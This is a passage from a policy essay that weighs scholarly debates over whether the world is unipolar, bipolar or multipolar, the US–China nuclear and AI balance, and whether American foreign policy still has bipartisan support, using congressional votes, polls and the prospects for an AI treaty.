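Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth apply a stricter standard. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), which came out before Lind's article, they argued that the United States was less dominant than it had been but still safely on top. Later that year, in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply*, they called the result "partial unipolarity". They wrote that polarity theory is about the number of roughly comparable states at the top, and that China is not comparable to the United States in military power, technology or alliances. They thought that even Russia keeping a fifth of Ukraine or China taking Taiwan would not transform the balance of power, as Soviet gains in the Cold War could have done.

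Lind would answer that the Soviet Union was not America's equal either. But the Soviet Union did match American military spending, and that is where China is furthest behind. Friedman also sees American military dominance as intact. Yet Brooks and Wohlforth themselves argued in an earlier *International Security* article that unipolarity was "totally inadequate" as a concept for tracking changes in America's position, and that China was in a class by itself. Both camps therefore rank the United States first, China second and everyone else far behind, but they disagree about how close China must be to the United States to count as a pole.

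Joshua Shifrinson sides with Lind in *The End of the American Era* (2023). He points out that Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles although both were much weaker than the leading state of their time. He would also give states credit for geography and nuclear weapons, which would rank India and Japan higher. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea could meet his standard too, and that every period would then be multipolar. Lind's numbers help here because they allow a low threshold that doesn't depend on each writer's judgement.

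John Mearsheimer is the best-known realist who thinks the world is already multipolar. In *War and International Politics* (2025), he counts Russia as a great power alongside the United States and China. Rajesh Rajagopalan objected in the journal's letters pages (Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2026). Mearsheimer dates Russia's return to about 2017, but Rajagopalan noted that its economy had fallen from about 11% of the size of America's in 1991 to 7% in 2024, and that it had kept its nuclear arsenal throughout. Mearsheimer answered that a great power needs a nuclear force that can survive an attack and enough conventional strength to give the leading state a serious fight. He cited a 2019 report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged Russia able to fight a major ground war with the West. The war in Ukraine is newer evidence, and it counts more against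 Mearsheimer than it does in Lind's argument, because Mearsheimer's definition depends on conventional fighting ability.

Emma Ashford starts from the growing weight of middle powers. In *America Can't Escape the Multipolar Order* (2025), she argues that the United States should accept a multipolar world instead of "artificially cleaving the world in two". In her own 2025 article, Lind accepts that middle powers have grown. Their share of world GDP doubled from about 15% in 1990 to 30% in 2022, and their share of military spending rose from 7% to 15%. But she argues that none has crossed the threshold for great-power status.

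Counting great powers by Lind's definition doesn't show how much two of them can impose on other countries. Lind predicts that countries near a superpower will have to choose sides, and she sees American pressure on Panama and Venezuela as an early sign. But the United States sent troops to Haiti in 1994, when it had no rival, so its behaviour in Latin America is weak evidence about polarity. The growth of the middle powers is also a reason to expect more countries to avoid choosing sides than did in the Cold War.

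### The readers' dispute about China

On LessWrong, the reader JanJoar argued that totals for GDP and military spending leave out much of what made the Soviet Union a superpower. It controlled critical territory in Eastern Europe, its opposition to the United States attracted other governments, and its nuclear force was as strong as the American one. JanJoar thought China had none of these advantages and, above all, no global network of allies. Another reader, Vecn, replied that China was trying to build such a network through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment in poorer countries.

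JanJoar is right that alliances matter. China has one formal defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has treaties with its NATO partners, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Lind's method measures each state's own resources, so it doesn't count the wealth of Germany and Japan toward American power. JanJoar's point about ideology is weaker, because Lind describes how China promotes state capitalism and respect for sovereignty abroad, trains foreign officials and sells surveillance technology to other governments.

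The two readers disagreed most about nuclear weapons. JanJoar wrote that the American arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's, that China had no significant force of submarine-launched missiles, and that the United States could probably destroy much of China's land-based force with minimal losses. JanJoar also thought China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first had left it with a stockpile rather than a force ready to launch. Vecn answered that extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its rival's cities, and that Chinese law would not bind China's leader to the promise.

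SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600, a ratio of about six to one. JanJoar's ratio fits only the warheads that SIPRI counts as deployed, 1,770 American and 24 Chinese. The claim about submarines is wrong, because China has six Jin-class submarines that carry 12 ballistic missiles each, and according to the US Defense Department they keep up near-continuous patrols. They are noisier than the 14 American boats and probably easier to find.

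China has also built more than 300 new missile silos. In its December 2025 report, the Defense Department judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. An American first strike would have to destroy these silos, the mobile launchers and any submarines at sea before they could fire. A few surviving missiles could kill millions of people, so no president could count on minimal losses. Vecn is right that a smaller arsenal can still deter. But the claim that China could destroy every major American city more than twice over depends on most of its missiles surviving and reaching their targets.

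### What a lead in AI would settle

Lind finds that states with a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP have been dangerous competitors. This suggests that an American lead in AI would not necessarily end the competition with China, though Lind does not discuss a race for advanced AI.

In Lind's view, a poorer state can compete provided it can produce the leading technologies of its day. She thinks China meets this condition, and in her 2025 article she writes that Xi Jinping's tighter political control has not prevented China's success in AI. In the interview with Kot, she said that American export controls keep the largest chipmaking machines out of China because machines the size of a building can't be smuggled. But China still obtains a lot of restricted technology, and the AI company DeepSeek showed that Chinese firms can innovate when such technology is scarce.

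Recent measurements support her. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which users cannot download. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity for downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese. Both comparisons probably understate the American lead because, as Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger unreleased models.

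The inference could still fail because GDP and military spending usually change slowly, while AI systems already do a growing share of the research that improves AI. A lead of a few months might therefore grow into an advantage unlike anything in Lind's data. But the closest precedent suggests that such an advantage would not end the rivalry. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union competed with it anyway. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to end the rivalry should be able to explain why its effect would differ from that of the atomic monopoly.

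A state that is behind might also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its projects, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected that a state may not see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that spies can learn a great deal from poorly protected AI companies. Even with good spies, a government might have only weeks to confirm their reports and decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

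## Whether American foreign policy has lost its bipartisan support

Lind's figures measure American strength, but not whether the two parties will keep using it for the same ends. Allies and rivals have less reason to trust an American promise if the next president may drop it. Many scholars think Republicans and Democrats agreed on foreign policy in the early Cold War and have agreed less and less since. Friedman argues that the parties still agree on most of what they agreed on then.

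### The consensus and two views of its fate

Friedman starts with the presidencies of Harry Truman, a Democrat, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, which together ran from 1945 to 1961. He says both parties backed four commitments in those years, and he calls them the "Truman-Eisenhower consensus":

- military preponderance: enough strength to stop any other country from dominating the world's most important economic regions;
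- defence of allies against attack by other states, through NATO and a set of treaties in East Asia;
- trade networks, above all the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lowered tariffs among its members;
- multilateral institutions such as the United Nations.

These aims were mostly defensive. Truman and Eisenhower tried to contain the Soviet Union rather than remake other countries, and they spent the most on protecting rich industrial allies. Later presidents added much more. Lyndon Johnson sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam, Jimmy Carter promoted human rights, and presidents after the Cold War took on nation-building and climate change.

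According to the erosion thesis, the parties have lost their common ground, while according to Friedman's enlargement thesis, they still have it and are quarrelling about goals that presidents have added to it. Falling support for the four commitments in either party would favour erosion, whereas steady support, with disputes confined to the newer goals, would favour enlargement. The parties fight bitterly over climate policy, for example, but they never agreed to spend heavily on it, so the fight is not evidence of a lost consensus.

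### How Friedman compares the two periods

Friedman compares congressional votes and polls from the Truman and Eisenhower years with those from the fifteen years before his article, choosing similar bills and similarly worded questions. To see what the parties criticise, he then uses the Manifesto Project, a Berlin database that sorts statements in party platforms by topic. The project codes 113 statements in the platforms from 2004 to 2020 as negative about military power. Of these, 45 criticise the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and only 13 suggest a smaller military budget or presence.

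Platforms are a weak test, because parties write them to win elections and seldom use them to attack popular alliances. The Republicans also reused their 2016 platform in 2020, so these data reflect little of Trump's first term.

Friedman ends by arguing that neither Truman nor Eisenhower could have won bipartisan support for the policies that divide the parties today. The closest match for the Iraq War is Truman's decision to invade North Korea after driving its army out of the South. By 1952, only 35% of voters thought the Korean War had been worth fighting, about the same as the 33% who thought this about the Iraq War in 2008. Congress also refused to approve the International Trade Organization, Truman's plan for a body much like today's World Trade Organization.

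The Senate even came within one vote of passing a constitutional amendment to limit the president's power to make international agreements. This supports Friedman's view that the golden age is a myth. But it also suggests that support for multilateral institutions was shallow in the 1950s, so today's support can more easily look as strong.

### Military spending

The House of Representatives passed annual military budgets by an average of 367–2 from 1946 to 1961 and 339–80 in Friedman's recent period, so the share of votes against rose from about 0.5% to 19%. Friedman calls this opposition marginal because it does not threaten the bills and because the latest budget, $886 billion, was about 70% larger than Eisenhower's last one after inflation. But military spending also fell from about 9% of GDP to 3%, so members of Congress are now voting for a lighter burden on the economy.

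Whether this counts as stability depends on the definition. Friedman treats a commitment as bipartisan if most voters and politicians in each party support it. The 339–80 average would pass that test even if all 80 opponents belonged to one party, since a party usually has over 200 House members. But a commitment can pass whether opposition is 0.5% or 19%, so the test cannot detect a gradual loss of support. The votes show that support has fallen from near-unanimity, but that most members of each party still vote in favor.

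The polls changed less. In 28 early surveys, an average of 25% wanted more military spending and 19% wanted less. In 56 recent ones, the averages were 31% and 29%. Support for cuts grew by ten points and support for increases by six, so the public is more divided but has not turned against the military. YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (May 2026) found 34% for more spending and 29% for less. National averages cannot show a split between the parties, because they would be the same even if everyone who wanted more spending were a Republican and everyone who wanted less were a Democrat.

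Recent House votes on the annual defence bill look worse for Friedman than his average does:

| House vote | For–against | Share against |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1946–61 | 367–2 | 0.5% |
| Friedman's recent average | 339–80 | 19% |
| Final bill, December 2023 | 310–118 | 28% |
| Final bill, December 2024 | 281–140 | 33% |
| Final bill, December 2025 | 312–112 | 26% |
| House version, July 2026 | 216–212 | 50% |

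The 2024 bill fails Friedman's own test for bipartisan support, because most House Democrats voted against it. They objected mainly to a clause restricting medical care for transgender children in military families, which had nothing to do with military power.

In July 2026 the House passed its defense bill in a vote that split almost entirely by party. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee 2026) reports that Democrats voted no because of Trump's war with Iran. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version, which got 50 of the 60 votes it needed (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Democrats Block Advancement of $1.1 Trillion NDAA Over Iran War*). The House also passed its first version narrowly in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but then passed a compromise with the Senate by the wider margins in the table.

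Friedman could fairly say that the Iran war is another goal outside the old consensus. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that by voting for anything in defence "we are de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". Democrats had withdrawn their votes for the ordinary military budget because of a dispute over a new war. So even if disputes start over new goals, they can spread to the old commitments.

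Spending levels were also part of the fight, which The Hill called partisan in a report that Corky (2026) reposted on the site Drudge Retort as *Senate Dems Block $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill*. The White House wanted to raise total military spending by nearly half, to $1.5 trillion. A party can oppose that increase and still want the United States to have the world's strongest armed forces.

### Allies, trade and institutions

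Friedman's evidence on alliances is strong. The Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95–1 in 2022, a wider margin than it gave the original treaty in 1949. On trade, he points out that the average American tariff fell from 7.2% in 1961 to 3.0%.

The United Nations is a harder case for Friedman's argument, because the share of Americans who think it does a good job fell from 57% to 36%. He attributes this to the UN's growing economic and social agenda, and most criticisms of such bodies in the party platforms concern newer programmes or treaties that the United States never joined. But the poll asked about the UN's overall performance, so it cannot show that people still support the older work.

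In April 2024, 112 of 218 House Republicans voted against more aid to Ukraine. Friedman places this dispute outside the consensus, partly because Ukraine is not a treaty ally. But South Korea was not a treaty ally in 1950 either, and he counts Truman's defence of it as consistent with the consensus. The cases do differ, since Truman and Eisenhower never took responsibility for Eastern Europe. Still, the enlargement thesis is hard to refute if its defender can exclude each serious dispute from the consensus after it appears.

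### An older argument in the same journal

In *Dead Center* (2007), Kupchan and Trubowitz argued that bipartisan support for American foreign policy had eroded. They counted how often the two parties voted together in Congress. Between 1941 and 1968, the parties did so in nearly three out of four votes on foreign policy. By the mid-1990s, such cooperation had fallen to its lowest level since the Second World War. Kupchan and Trubowitz blamed the loss of a Soviet rival that had forced the parties to cooperate, and changes at home such as the South's move from the Democrats to the Republicans.

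Chaudoin, Milner and Tingley replied in *The Center Still Holds* (2010) that this count mixed two kinds of vote. Almost 30% of the House votes in their own data were procedural votes, which set the rules for a debate rather than decide policy. Members usually follow their party on these, and did so increasingly after 1970. About 80% of votes on the final passage of foreign-policy bills were bipartisan throughout the period from 1953 to 2003. In *The Illusion of Liberal Internationalism's Revival* (2010), Kupchan and Trubowitz answered that the gap between the parties had continued under Barack Obama, which they took as a sign of lasting change.

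Chaudoin and his colleagues showed that the original count exaggerated the decline in bipartisanship. But final votes exaggerate agreement, because before holding one, leaders often remove what the other party will not accept. Procedural votes can also decide policy, as when one stopped the defence bill in the Senate in July 2026.

Friedman concedes that support may have peaked between his two periods, most likely in the years after the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gives two main reasons for comparing the end points anyway. Defenders of the erosion thesis usually treat the early Cold War as the peak, and a later peak that did not last would fit his claim that ambitious goals lose support. These are good replies to other scholars but less useful to someone planning for the next ten years, who needs to know whether support is falling now.

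### Trump's second term

Before the 2024 election, Friedman warned that Trump might leave NATO or raise tariffs, but argued that Trump's views on both were "idiosyncratic" and did not reflect a division between the parties. Testing this argument therefore requires looking at whether other Republicans agree with Trump, since his actions in office alone cannot refute it.

Most Republicans and Democrats disagree about tariffs. In April 2025, Trump put a tariff of at least 10% on most imports. That October, the Senate voted 51–47 to end the national emergency he had used to justify it, but only four Republicans supported the resolution, and all 47 votes against it were Republican. Voters are similarly divided. In a July 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026), 76% of Republicans wanted trade restrictions to protect American jobs, in line with their answers since 2018. Among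 Democrats, 61% wanted no restrictions, up from 34% a year earlier.

Friedman had relied on a 2023 poll in which 64% of Republicans called trade good for the economy. That result was sound, since 79% of all Americans said the same in 2025. But people can like trade and still want tariffs, so he could not tell from this question whether Republicans would resist Trump's policy. Some Republicans may have adopted Trump's view simply because he holds it, but it is no longer idiosyncratic now that three-quarters of the party shares it.

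The claim about NATO has held up better. In June 2026, 55% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats wanted to keep or increase the American commitment to the alliance (Chicago Council, *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit*, 2026). *Americans Are Not Giving Up on NATO* (Reagan Institute, 2026) found that 61% of self-described MAGA Republicans thought staying in NATO mattered to American security and prosperity. When Trump said that spring that he was considering withdrawal, Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Thom Tillis opposed him and Rand Paul supported him (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Americans Back NATO, Republicans Split Along Trump Party Lines*, 2026). A December 2023 law bars a president from leaving without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though Paul thinks Trump could leave without the Senate's approval.

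The trend gives less support to Friedman's argument. Republican support for the NATO commitment fell nine points in a year to 59% in 2025, when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) recorded a 32-point gap between the parties, the widest it had ever found. The further fall to 55% in 2026 could be chance, because only some of the 1,038 people polled that year were Republicans. But the 13-point drop over two years is probably real, and another drop that size would leave most Republicans outside the consensus.

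### Can Friedman and Lind both be right?

Friedman writes that America's claim to military preponderance is, if anything, "stronger today" than in the early Cold War. This seems to conflict with Lind's finding that China is ahead of the Soviet Union on almost everything except military spending. Buck Shlegeris quotes Lind's finding just before he turns to Friedman's article but does not mention the conflict.

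Friedman and Lind can both be right about the present, because Friedman compares military forces, while Lind's result comes mainly from China's economy. The Soviet Union matched American military spending and had superior conventional forces in Europe, so the West relied on nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. China spends far less on its military than the United States does and would have to cross the sea to attack most of America's Asian allies.

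Friedman's claim is less secure than it sounds. In a footnote, he cites an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that China's true military budget is about as large as America's. He replies that the balance would then resemble the one with the Soviet Union, so American preponderance would be "not obviously lower" than before, which is a much weaker claim than "stronger". His finding also may not last, since China could afford to spend far more.

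Kupchan and Trubowitz thought a powerful rival helped to hold the parties together. If Lind is right that China is stronger than the Soviet Union was, its rise should have brought the parties closer. Trump and Joe Biden did follow fairly similar policies towards China. Yet in July 2025, 66% of Republicans but only 44% of Democrats told the Chicago Council that China was a critical threat. This gap suggests that Kupchan and Trubowitz were right to suspect that domestic causes of division would prove more important than foreign ones.

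### What this implies for an AI treaty

Friedman expects the least cooperation between the parties in areas that include agreements with countries that are not core allies and regulating AI, which he mentions in a single parenthesis. He gives no evidence about AI, so applying his argument to an AI treaty is an inference. An AI treaty with China would fall into both areas. It would also be a form of arms control, which he places outside the consensus because neither Truman nor Eisenhower produced a significant agreement.

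That absence is weak evidence of partisan resistance. Friedman attributes it to the two presidents' distrust of Moscow, not to objections from either party. When later presidents reached agreements, the Senate often approved them easily. It voted 80–19 for a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, 88–2 for limits on missile defences in 1972 and 93–5 for Ronald Reagan's treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1988. Support has since narrowed. The Senate rejected a complete test ban in 1999, with nearly all Republicans against it, and Republicans cast all 26 votes against the New START treaty with Russia in 2010. An AI treaty would probably meet partisan resistance today, but the votes of recent decades are better evidence for this than the Truman-Eisenhower consensus is.

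The parties do not divide so neatly on domestic AI rules. In May 2025 House Republicans passed, without any Democratic votes, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the clause. That margin exaggerates the senators' agreement, since some Republicans abandoned the clause only after a compromise collapsed. Trump returned to the idea with an executive order that December, although Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted states to keep their powers. A politician who defends state AI laws may still reject limits agreed with Beijing, so these events are weak evidence of support for a treaty.

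Voters are more clearly divided over China. In the Chicago Council poll published in January 2026, 66% of Democrats but 33% of Republicans favoured friendly cooperation with China. In earlier decades, support was generally above 60% in both parties. The question did not mention AI, and someone who distrusts China might still want a treaty that limits Chinese AI and lets inspectors check compliance.

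Much would also depend on who proposed the treaty. It would need two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party has held since the 1960s. A Democratic president with 50 Democratic senators would have to persuade 17 Republicans, most of whose voters oppose friendly cooperation with China. A Republican president might win over Republican senators more easily, as Reagan did with his missile treaty, but could lose some Democrats. When a president takes up a cause, the other party's voters can move far within a year, as the 27-point swing among Democrats on tariffs shows.
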